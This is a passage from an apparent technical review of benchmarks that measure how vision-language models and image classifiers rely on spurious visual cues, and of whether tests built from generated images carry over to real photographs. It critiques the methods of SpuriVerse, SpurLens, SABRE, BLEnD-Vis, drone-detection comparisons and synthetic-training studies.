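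This process left 124 questions, each of which they count as one type of spurious correlation. Each question is paired with its original photograph and with the ten generated images that contain the feature, for a total of 1,364 question-image pairs.

The fourth step tests the suspected cause, which makes SpuriVerse more informative than a collection of failures like ImageNet-D. But ten images per scene is a small sample. If the feature had no effect and a model got half of the images right, it would still do at least three images worse on the group with the feature about 13% of the time. With three such models, about a third of the questions would pass by chance. Since 64% passed, chance can't explain most of them, but some of the 124 may have little to do with the feature named. The two groups also show separately generated scenes rather than edited versions of the same scene, so they can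 differ in other ways.

Some of the 124 fit the term "spurious correlation" only loosely. About a third involve objects that often occur together. For example, ski poles lead a model to say that a person on foot is skiing. But the largest category, at 37%, is "visual predominance", in which the model describes the most prominent thing in the picture instead of the one the question is about. This error doesn't require a correlation in the training data.

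Yang, Lee and colleagues tested 15 models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
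| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original photographs. GPT-4o was bound to do badly, because the researchers kept only questions it had got wrong. A model that merely found the questions hard would score near chance, so the other models' lower scores suggest that they tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o.

The gap between the first and last columns, up to 65 points, overstates the effect of the features because the ordinary questions were not selected for making models fail. A fairer test would compare generated images with and without the feature, but the main results omit the images without it.

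The ranking is also unreliable, because each model answered only 124 questions about photographs. Between an earlier version of the paper and the final one, Llama 3.2 11B fell from 37.9%, which had tied it for first place, to 25.3%, and LLaVA-1.6 rose from 15.3% to 29.7%.

### What fine-tuning on SpuriVerse teaches

Yang, Lee and colleagues then gave two models further training on some types of spurious correlation and tested them on others. They held out about 25 types in each of five splits and averaged the scores.

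| Further training | Held-out photographs, Llama | Held-out photographs, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original photographs | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with the feature | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

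Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar kinds of spurious features. Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore shortcuts in general. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 percentage points, which they take as a sign that models normally depend on shortcuts.

But the models may simply have learned to answer "B". *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) used 1,200 SpuriVerse questions to test a different method and found that option B was correct in more than 60% of them. A model that always answered "B" would therefore beat all 15 untrained models and do badly on ordinary questions. Llama's 59.2% after training on the original photographs is about what always answering "B" would give.

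The rule can't account for scores near 80%. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong in SpuriVerse but usually right elsewhere. The models in the last row of the table provide some evidence against this, because they also trained on ordinary questions and still improved by about 30 points on the held-out photographs. Shuffling the answer options before training would show how much of the improvement came from the options' positions. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* shuffled the options for its own tests.

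GPT-4o also did better when Yang, Lee and colleagues told it to describe possible spurious features and answer without using them. Its score on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. The researchers consider this insufficient because the best result with any of the three models they tried was 51.6%, 11 points above chance. GPT-4o's improvement is still large for a few extra sentences in the prompt, although the instruction may also have steered the model away from obvious answers.

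### SpurLens measures missed and invented objects

SpuriVerse can't contain features that mislead other models but not GPT-4o. *SpurLens* instead starts from an object and searches for the feature that most affects the model being tested.

GPT-4 first lists up to 32 things that often appear near the object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and then removes unsuitable suggestions such as parts of the object itself. An object detector scores each photograph for the presence of each remaining cue. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and ask the model in three different wordings whether the object is there. They do this separately for photographs with and without the object, which gives two gaps:

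recognition gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When a picture had no hydrant, the model wrongly detected one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

The next table shows how often each model answered "yes" on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The figures are percentages averaged across object types.

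| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

These recognition gaps are inflated because the researchers tried many cues for each object and reported the one with the largest gap. Even meaningless cues would produce a gap this way. To measure this effect, they ranked the photographs at random 16 times and took the largest gap, which was 8 to 11 points on COCO for the four models they checked. The real cues produced gaps of 15 to 20 points, only about 6 to 10 points more than the random rankings. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious features, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points with real cues and 5.3 with random rankings.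 If more than 16 cues per object survived the filters, the random figures are too low.

Photographs without the cue may also show the object from further away or partly hidden, the same problem that complicates CounterAnimal. The hallucination gap avoids this problem because it uses images that don't contain the object. Its main weakness is missing labels. If an object is present but nobody labelled it, a correct "yes" counts as a hallucination. The researchers dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason.

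They have no random baseline for hallucinations, but they repeated the test with the photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues had collected, which show a spurious feature without its object. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 9.5% of them, compared with 1.1% of random ImageNet photographs. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 3.2% and 0.3%. The gaps are small in absolute terms but hard to attribute to the choice of features, because nobody had chosen them for their effect on vision-language models.

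The 2026 revision of *SpurLens* added Qwen3.5, a newer model than Qwen2-VL. Qwen3.5 did better on COCO but worse on 100 ImageNet classes, where its recognition gap was 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL, and it reported absent objects in 18.8% of the photographs with the cue, compared with 12.1%. The researchers caution against ranking models by these results, since they tested each model on the cues that affect it most, but the results show that the newer model still relies on spurious cues.

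They also tried naming the strongest cue in the prompt and telling the model that the cue is not evidence of the object. On HardImageNet, this warning changed the recognition gaps of three models by at most about 2 points, and in two cases the gap grew. It reduced hallucinations for all three models and roughly halved them for Qwen2-VL. The warning seems to make models less likely to say "yes" without helping them find objects in unusual places.

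Part of the problem arises before the language model is involved. Simple classifiers trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's vision component alone had recognition gaps about as large as the full model's. But the two sets of gaps correlated only weakly across classes, so the vision component doesn't fully explain the full model's gaps.

### Expectations about the world

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged chair may be relying on a learned association between chairs and four legs. Nothing next to the chair misled it, whereas a model that reports a hydrant because there is a road was misled by the surroundings. Researchers can test for reliance on the road by removing it and keeping the hydrant. To test for reliance on a learned association, they have to change the object itself, and they can also ask the question without a picture to find out how the model answers without one.

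Benchmarks of misleading images often mix several kinds of mistake. *MVI-Bench* (2025), for example, pairs normal images with misleading ones, but only a very small fraction of its cases involve spurious correlations.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, deliberately test expectations. Their SABRE-Prior benchmark has 600 images and 1,000 questions, divided into four sets of 100 cases:

- **Unexpected objects:** an editing model replaces an object that suits the scene with one that doesn't, such as a roll of tape in a warehouse with a bagel. The tested model has to say whether each object is visible in the original and in the edited picture.
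- **Unusual materials:** the same four-question design, with changes such as a ceramic mug that becomes furry.
- **Part counts:** the model counts the parts of an object that has an unusual number of them, such as the five-legged chair.
- **Unanswerable questions:** the model has to choose "unknown" when, for example, someone asks what is inside a closed box.

Only the first set comes close to testing a spurious feature, because the warehouse usually appears with tape. The last set tests whether a model responds that the answer isn't visible.

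The scores are percentages. In the first two sets, a case counts only if the model answers all four questions correctly.

| Model | Unexpected objects | Unusual materials | Part counts | Unanswerable questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
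| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

In their answers to the separate questions, the models usually noticed the unexpected object, with accuracy between 52% and 88%, but they also tended to report that the object it replaced was still there. Only 0% to 33% of their answers about the replaced object were correct. They correctly denied seeing the unexpected object in 62% to 94% of the original pictures, so they weren't simply saying "yes" to everything. This pattern is consistent with the scene influencing their answers, but the editors also chose replacements of a similar size or shape, so a model might mistake the bagel for the tape while also recognising it as a bagel.

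Lan and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer the candidate questions, discarded the ones it solved, and then had people check the rest. As on ImageNet-D, this filtering lowers the scores of Gemini and of any model that shares its errors. They compare Gemini's 22.3% on SABRE-Prior with its scores of 60% to 90% on five older benchmarks. They acknowledge that the filtering explains part of this difference, and the rule that all four answers in a case must be right explains some more. A model that gets 70% of individual questions right, with unrelated errors, would pass only 24% of the cases.

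It isn't clear how strict the filter was. If it had kept only Gemini's failures, Gemini should have scored close to zero in every category, but it scored 52% on materials and 26% on part counts. Reviewers could correct answers and repair images after the filtering, which may have turned some failures into successes.

The part-counting results have no baseline, because the models never count the legs of ordinary chairs. A wrong count could therefore come from expecting the usual number of parts or from poor counting. If most wrong answers were the usual number, such as four for a chair, this would suggest that the models relied on expectations.

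Lan and colleagues also checked whether the difficulty came from using generated pictures. They edited 20 real photographs in the same way, and Gemini counted the parts correctly in 6 of them (30%), compared with 26 of 100 generated pictures. With so few photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The edited photographs also contain generated parts, so the editing could still have caused errors.

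Lan and colleagues also limited answers to a few words and, where the settings allowed it, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the same models might do better in ordinary use.

### Current models on easy questions

None of the tests above includes the strongest models of late 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, including 316 with images. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. One family might ask how many mugs have no steam in each of four slightly different pictures.

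Each model answered every question six times. The consistency score estimates the chance that it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. If it answered variant *j* correctly *c*ⱼ times out of six, the family's score is

consistency = Πⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. This is a strict measure. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family gets C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

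| Model | Single try | Consistency | Consistency, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on consistency. Four people tried one question from each family without tools and got 90.8% right, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the families where fewer than three of the four succeeded.

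These questions also went through a mild form of failure selection. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of five to seven older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the question writing ended.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting (23%), so counting parts in SABRE-Prior would probably be difficult even if the objects were ordinary. More reasoning helped little on vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency on these tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, while its consistency on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%.

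The questions test a range of skills, such as reading text, identifying colours and following arrows, so a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to spurious features, such as keys overlapping on a ring. The closest match to SABRE-Prior is the 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A high score therefore shows that current models handle most simple visual questions, but not whether they still report hydrants in streets that have none.

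The repeated tries do expose a weakness in the other tests, which mostly score a single answer to each question. On average, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A spurious feature could cause either pattern, but random variation could also cause the second. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants together produced only 11. Random variation can't explain a failure that so many models share. That variant must be harder in some way, and comparing its image and wording with those of the other three could help find the cause.

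## Checking generated tests against photographs

Researchers generate test images because photographs of five-legged chairs or hydrants in warehouses are hard to find. But people will mostly use the models on photographs, so the results need to carry over. They can do so in three separate ways:

1. The score carries over if a model is about as accurate on the generated images as on photographs of the same things.
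2. The ranking carries over if the models that do better on the generated images also do better on photographs.
3. The cause carries over if the feature that makes a model fail on the generated images also makes it fail on photographs.

A test can manage one of these without the others. Suppose three models have the following accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Photographs | Generated test X | Generated test Y |
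|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 66 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 72 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 72 |

Test X underestimates every model by 15 points but ranks them correctly. Test Y has the right average, 70%, but puts the best model last. If *a* is a model's accuracy on photographs and *d* is the amount by which the generated test changes it, A stays ahead of B as long as

*d*_B − *d*_A < *a*_A − *a*_B

A ranking therefore survives if the generated images affect all the models about equally, or if the models are far apart to begin with.

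Models can have the same scores and rankings on generated images and photographs but fail for different reasons on each. For example, a model might score 80% on both but fail to recognize small animals in the photographs and animals on strange backgrounds in the generated images. Retraining it on varied backgrounds would then improve only its score on the generated images. To check whether the errors have the same cause, researchers need to experiment with photographs, as Vendrow and colleagues did when they photographed real plates with and without food.

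### One set of facts, two generators

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests everyday cultural knowledge from 16 countries and regions. A typical question shows a picture of a dish and asks which of four regions it goes with. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated the benchmark's 4,916 pictures. For a sample of 100 facts, the paper compares scores on these pictures with scores on photographs from the web and on pictures from an older generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives accuracy in percent.

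| Model | Photographs | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 83 | 63 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 78 | 55 | 76 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 68 | 47 | 67 |
| Average | 76.3 | 55.0 | 74.7 |

The older generator lowered accuracy by 21.3 points on average and the newer one by 1.7. The models ranked the same on all three sets of pictures because the older generator lowered every model's score by a similar amount, 20 to 23 points. With 100 facts, each point is one question, so the newer generator's true effect could be several points in either direction, but the older generator's effect is too large and too consistent to be chance.

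Low scores on earlier generated benchmarks may therefore be due largely to the generator. Spawrious and ImageNet-D used versions of Stable Diffusion that are older than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But adding 21 points would not correct those scores, because the generator's effect depends on the task and can even raise scores. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 did better on ImageNet-D's unselected pool than on ImageNet's photographs. It is still safer to compare two sets of pictures from the same generator, such as snowy and plain ones.

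Similar scores on photographs and on the newer generator's pictures also don't show that the models used the same clues. Tan and colleagues gave the generator the region as well as the dish, and they warn that it may have added stereotyped details. For example, a picture of a Spanish dish might include a tiled wall, and a model could answer "Spain" from the wall. On the full benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose the right region 49% of the time when it was given the name of the dish or object, and 85% when it was given a picture instead. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a picture can show a regional version of a dish that the name alone doesn't identify. Photographs contain background clues too, but including the correct region in the generator's prompt risks adding new spurious ones.

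### Choosing a model for a drone

Developers often use a benchmark to choose a model, so the ranking can matter more to them than the scores. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated images would lead to the same choice of model for drones as photographs. They did in one case but not in another.

In the first case, four systems had to find debris on roads. The researchers gave frames from real drone videos to an image editor, told it to add debris, and had people check the results and draw a box around each piece. They compared 200 of these images with 76 separate photographs, and both sets had about 5.5 pieces of debris per image. The score is

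F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

| System | F1, photographs | F1, generated | False alarms per photograph | False alarms per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

Every score fell, but the models' order stayed the same. Zhi and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of each set of images, and Gemini came first in every resample. The resampling didn't reliably separate the other three, so their order is less certain.

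The systems ranked the same on generated images as on photographs, but their mistakes differed. On photographs, Rex-Omni missed about 3.2 pieces of debris and raised 1.9 false alarms per image. On generated images, it missed about as many pieces but raised 10.2 false alarms. A developer working from the generated images would try to reduce false alarms, even though missed debris is the bigger problem on photographs. Some of the false alarms could be small bits of clutter that the editor added and nobody labelled, but the study doesn't show whether this happened.

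In the second case, four detectors trained on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, had to find eight kinds of road user, such as pedestrians, cars and vans. The researchers tested them on 1,610 VisDrone photographs and on 446 generated scenes of fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

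| Detector | Photographs | Generated scenes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | +5.92 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | +19.99 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | +12.38 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | +12.98 |

All four detectors scored higher on the generated scenes than on photographs, but Faster R-CNN went from first to last. Their scores on photographs were within 2.2 points of each other, while their gains differed by up to 14 points, so the order could easily change. In the debris case, Gemini led by 20 points on photographs, and its score also fell the least on the generated images. Matching rankings for one group of models therefore don't guarantee matching rankings for another, especially if the new models' scores are closer together.

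Object size may be one reason the generated scenes helped some detectors more than others, though Zhi and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They compared the generated scenes with 194 photographs of the same five situations, using the smallest quarter of the photographed objects in each situation to define "small". Only 0.35% of the objects in the generated water rescues and 1.05% in the generated illegal parking scenes were that small. Larger objects are usually easier to find, which would help explain why every score rose. Faster R-CNN would also have lost its advantage if its strength is finding small objects, but nobody tested this.

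The images also differed in content, with pedestrians in 81% of the illegal parking photographs and none of the generated versions. More importantly, the researchers compared the detectors' scores on generated water rescues and fires with their scores on VisDrone's ordinary drone photographs. Real photographs of water rescues might have changed the ranking too. The 194 photographs could have helped check this, but the researchers used them only to compare image contents. The second case shows that a generated test needs more than the right labels, but it is weak evidence that generation itself changed the ranking.

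### Street scenes and household objects

Two other comparisons also found lower scores on artificial images, though the artificial images and the photographs showed different scenes. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on 100 Montreal street scenes, half of them photographs and half generated with Stable Diffusion XL. The models answered 30 questions about each scene, on subjects from seating and vegetation to the overall impression, and Mushkani compared their answers with those of 12 local participants.

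All seven models agreed less with the participants on the generated scenes than on the photographs, but their ranking didn't change. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, describes the drop as slight. The generated scenes weren't copies of the photographed ones, so they may have been harder to describe. The participants may also have disagreed more about the generated scenes. Models tended to score higher on questions where people agreed with one another, so more disagreement would lower their scores even if they recognised everything equally well in both sets.

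In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) gave models two images and asked which objects appeared in both. Some images were photographs the researchers took, and others were scenes rendered with a video game engine. The models generally did worse on the rendered scenes. Ross and colleagues don't discuss whether the models ranked in the same order on both kinds of images.

The gap was smaller for weaker models, but PerceptionLM 3B, for example, answered only 1% of all the questions correctly, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that rendered scenes are a better substitute for photographs when testing weaker models. Unusual content in the rendered scenes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control and green marble backgrounds, could also explain some of the difficulty. Much of that content would be just as unusual in a photograph.

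Classifiers don't always score lower on generated images than on photographs meant to show the same change. In the comparison of CNS-Bench with OOD-CV, the classifier did better on generated images of bad weather than on photographs of it.

### Evidence from training on generated images

Two studies from 2026 trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on photographs. Both mainly concern training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about generated tests. A few hundred pictures of benches in swimming pools could be a useful test but a bad training set, because a classifier needs to see benches in many other places to learn what a bench is.

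Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025. With each one they made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Source of the training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
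|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Newer generators tended to produce worse training data, although the decline wasn't steady. Accuracy on images from the same generator didn't predict accuracy on photographs. A developer who chose among these classifiers by the last column would pick the one trained on SDXL Turbo images, which misclassifies nine out of ten photographs.

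Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a lack of variety. Given a short prompt, a newer generator often puts the object clearly in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background. They measured variety by coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close to them in CLIP's representation. Using detailed descriptions of real photographs as prompts increased coverage and produced better classifiers.

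A lack of variety also weakens a test, because images of large, centred dogs can't reveal that a classifier misses small or half-hidden ones. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested a classifier trained on photographs, it generally did well on the generated images, and the images from newer generators tended to be easier. In *BLEnD-Vis*, the newer generator's pictures were about as hard as photographs. Both results are possible because a better generator draws the requested object more reliably, which removes errors that were the generator's fault, but it may also leave out the awkward views that make photographs difficult. Automatic filters can make this worse, as Dünkel and colleagues found with CLIP.

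Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, matched the content of photographs and generated images more closely. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, had a model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four recent generators. A network then learned to tell the photographs from the generated images almost perfectly. The generators must therefore leave traces that a network can detect, even when a person would mistake the image for a photograph.

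In theory, such traces could make a generated test worthless. Suppose a share *s* of photographs has properties that the generator never produces. A classifier could get every generated image right and every one of those photographs wrong:

error on generated images = 0, error on photographs = *s*

A network can classify generated images correctly but fail on photographs, and no amount of testing on generated images would reveal this. To show that real networks can behave this way, Odunlami and colleagues trained some on correctly labeled generated images and incorrectly labeled photographs. In the most extreme result, the error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs.

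Nobody would train a network like that by accident, and ordinary training gave much better results. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated images alone, and the designs that made fewer errors on new generated images also tended to make fewer on photographs. The relationship was closest for the generator Qwen-Image, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation between designs (*r*² = 0.92).

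A likely reason is that an ordinary network rarely changes its answer abruptly between similar images. Odunlami and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class problems. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's score for image *x*, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let *L* be the most that the score can change per unit of distance between images. If *f*(*x*) is 3 and *L* is 0.5, every image less than 6 units away gets the same answer. The correct answer could also change within that distance, so the proof uses the smaller of two values:

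reach of *x* = min { |*f*(*x*)| / *L*, |*f*\*(*x*)| / *L*\* }

Here *f*\* is the score of an ideal classifier and *L*\* is the most it can change. The classifier's error on photographs can then exceed the ideal classifier's by at most the share of photographs that are not within reach of any correctly classified generated image. This result applies to any classifier that meets the conditions, whatever it trained on, so it also covers tests. It has limited practical use because nobody knows the ideal classifier's score for real photographs.

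The correlation also has limits. The 90 designs ranged from simple networks to much more sophisticated ones, and separating weak designs from strong ones is easier than ranking four detectors that are 2 points apart. All 90 designs had trained on generated images, while most models that people test have trained on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues still call error on generated images an unreliable guide to performance on photographs, and recommend using photographs to choose between models.

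### Features outside the prompt

A text prompt controls only what its writer thinks to mention. Someone testing a classifier on cartons might ask for images of cartons on beaches, in kitchens and in snow, but none of those prompts would reveal the watermark that Li and colleagues found in ImageNet's carton photographs.

Other features are hard to put into words. Cameras differ in the noise their sensors add and in how they sharpen and compress pictures. If most training photographs of badgers came from trail cameras, a classifier could learn to recognise badgers partly by the noise in the picture. The prompt "a badger, trail camera photo" might produce a dark picture in the right style, but it doesn't let the researcher control the noise of a particular sensor.

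*When Pretty Isn't Useful* contains two experiments that show how little a prompt affects fine detail. In the first, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it has to rely on texture. Replacing the class names with detailed descriptions made the generated images much better training data for ordinary networks, but hardly helped the patch-based network.

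Many generators work on a compressed version of a picture and then expand it to full size. In the second experiment, Adamkiewicz and colleagues put ordinary photographs through this compression and expansion without using prompts. They trained networks on the results and tested those networks on unaltered photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Compression from | Whole picture | Coarse patterns only | Fine detail only |
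|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 64.5 | 51.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| SDXL | 69.7 | 62.8 | 37.1 |
| Flux | 70.6 | 63.4 | 37.7 |

Networks that could use only fine detail lost about 14 points, while those that could use only coarse patterns lost less than 2. So some of the difference between generated images and photographs comes from a step that the prompt doesn't influence. Image editors that work on compressed pictures apply the same step to every photograph they alter, which may be one reason accuracy falls on control edits.

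Differences between generated images and photographs can make a classifier seem more or less reliant on a spurious feature than it is. A classifier that depends on natural texture might fail on a generated badger for reasons unrelated to the background in the prompt. The test might also miss a classifier's dependence on camera noise, because the images don't vary that noise realistically. Researchers can add some kinds of noise and compression after generation, as ImageNet-C does to photographs, but only if they suspect that these matter.

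Generated tests are also limited because the generator and the tested model may have learned the same associations, since developers often train both on pictures from the web. If web pictures of fire hydrants usually show a street, a generator prompted with "a fire hydrant" will usually draw a street too. A model that relies on the street to recognize hydrants will do well on those pictures, so the test won't reveal that reliance.

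Asking a generator for an object in an unusual setting helps only if the generator can leave out the object's usual surroundings. Suppose a researcher requests 100 pictures of hydrants in warehouses, and the generator adds a kerb or road markings to 40 of them. A model that recognises hydrants only from such cues would score 40% instead of 0%, so the test would understate its reliance on them.

How often this happens is unclear. Tan and colleagues warn about stereotyped details, but neither their study nor the other comparisons with photographs measured how much those details change a model's score. Photographs from the web contain the same associations, so they don't solve the problem, but photographs staged for a benchmark, like those in ObjectNet, can avoid it.
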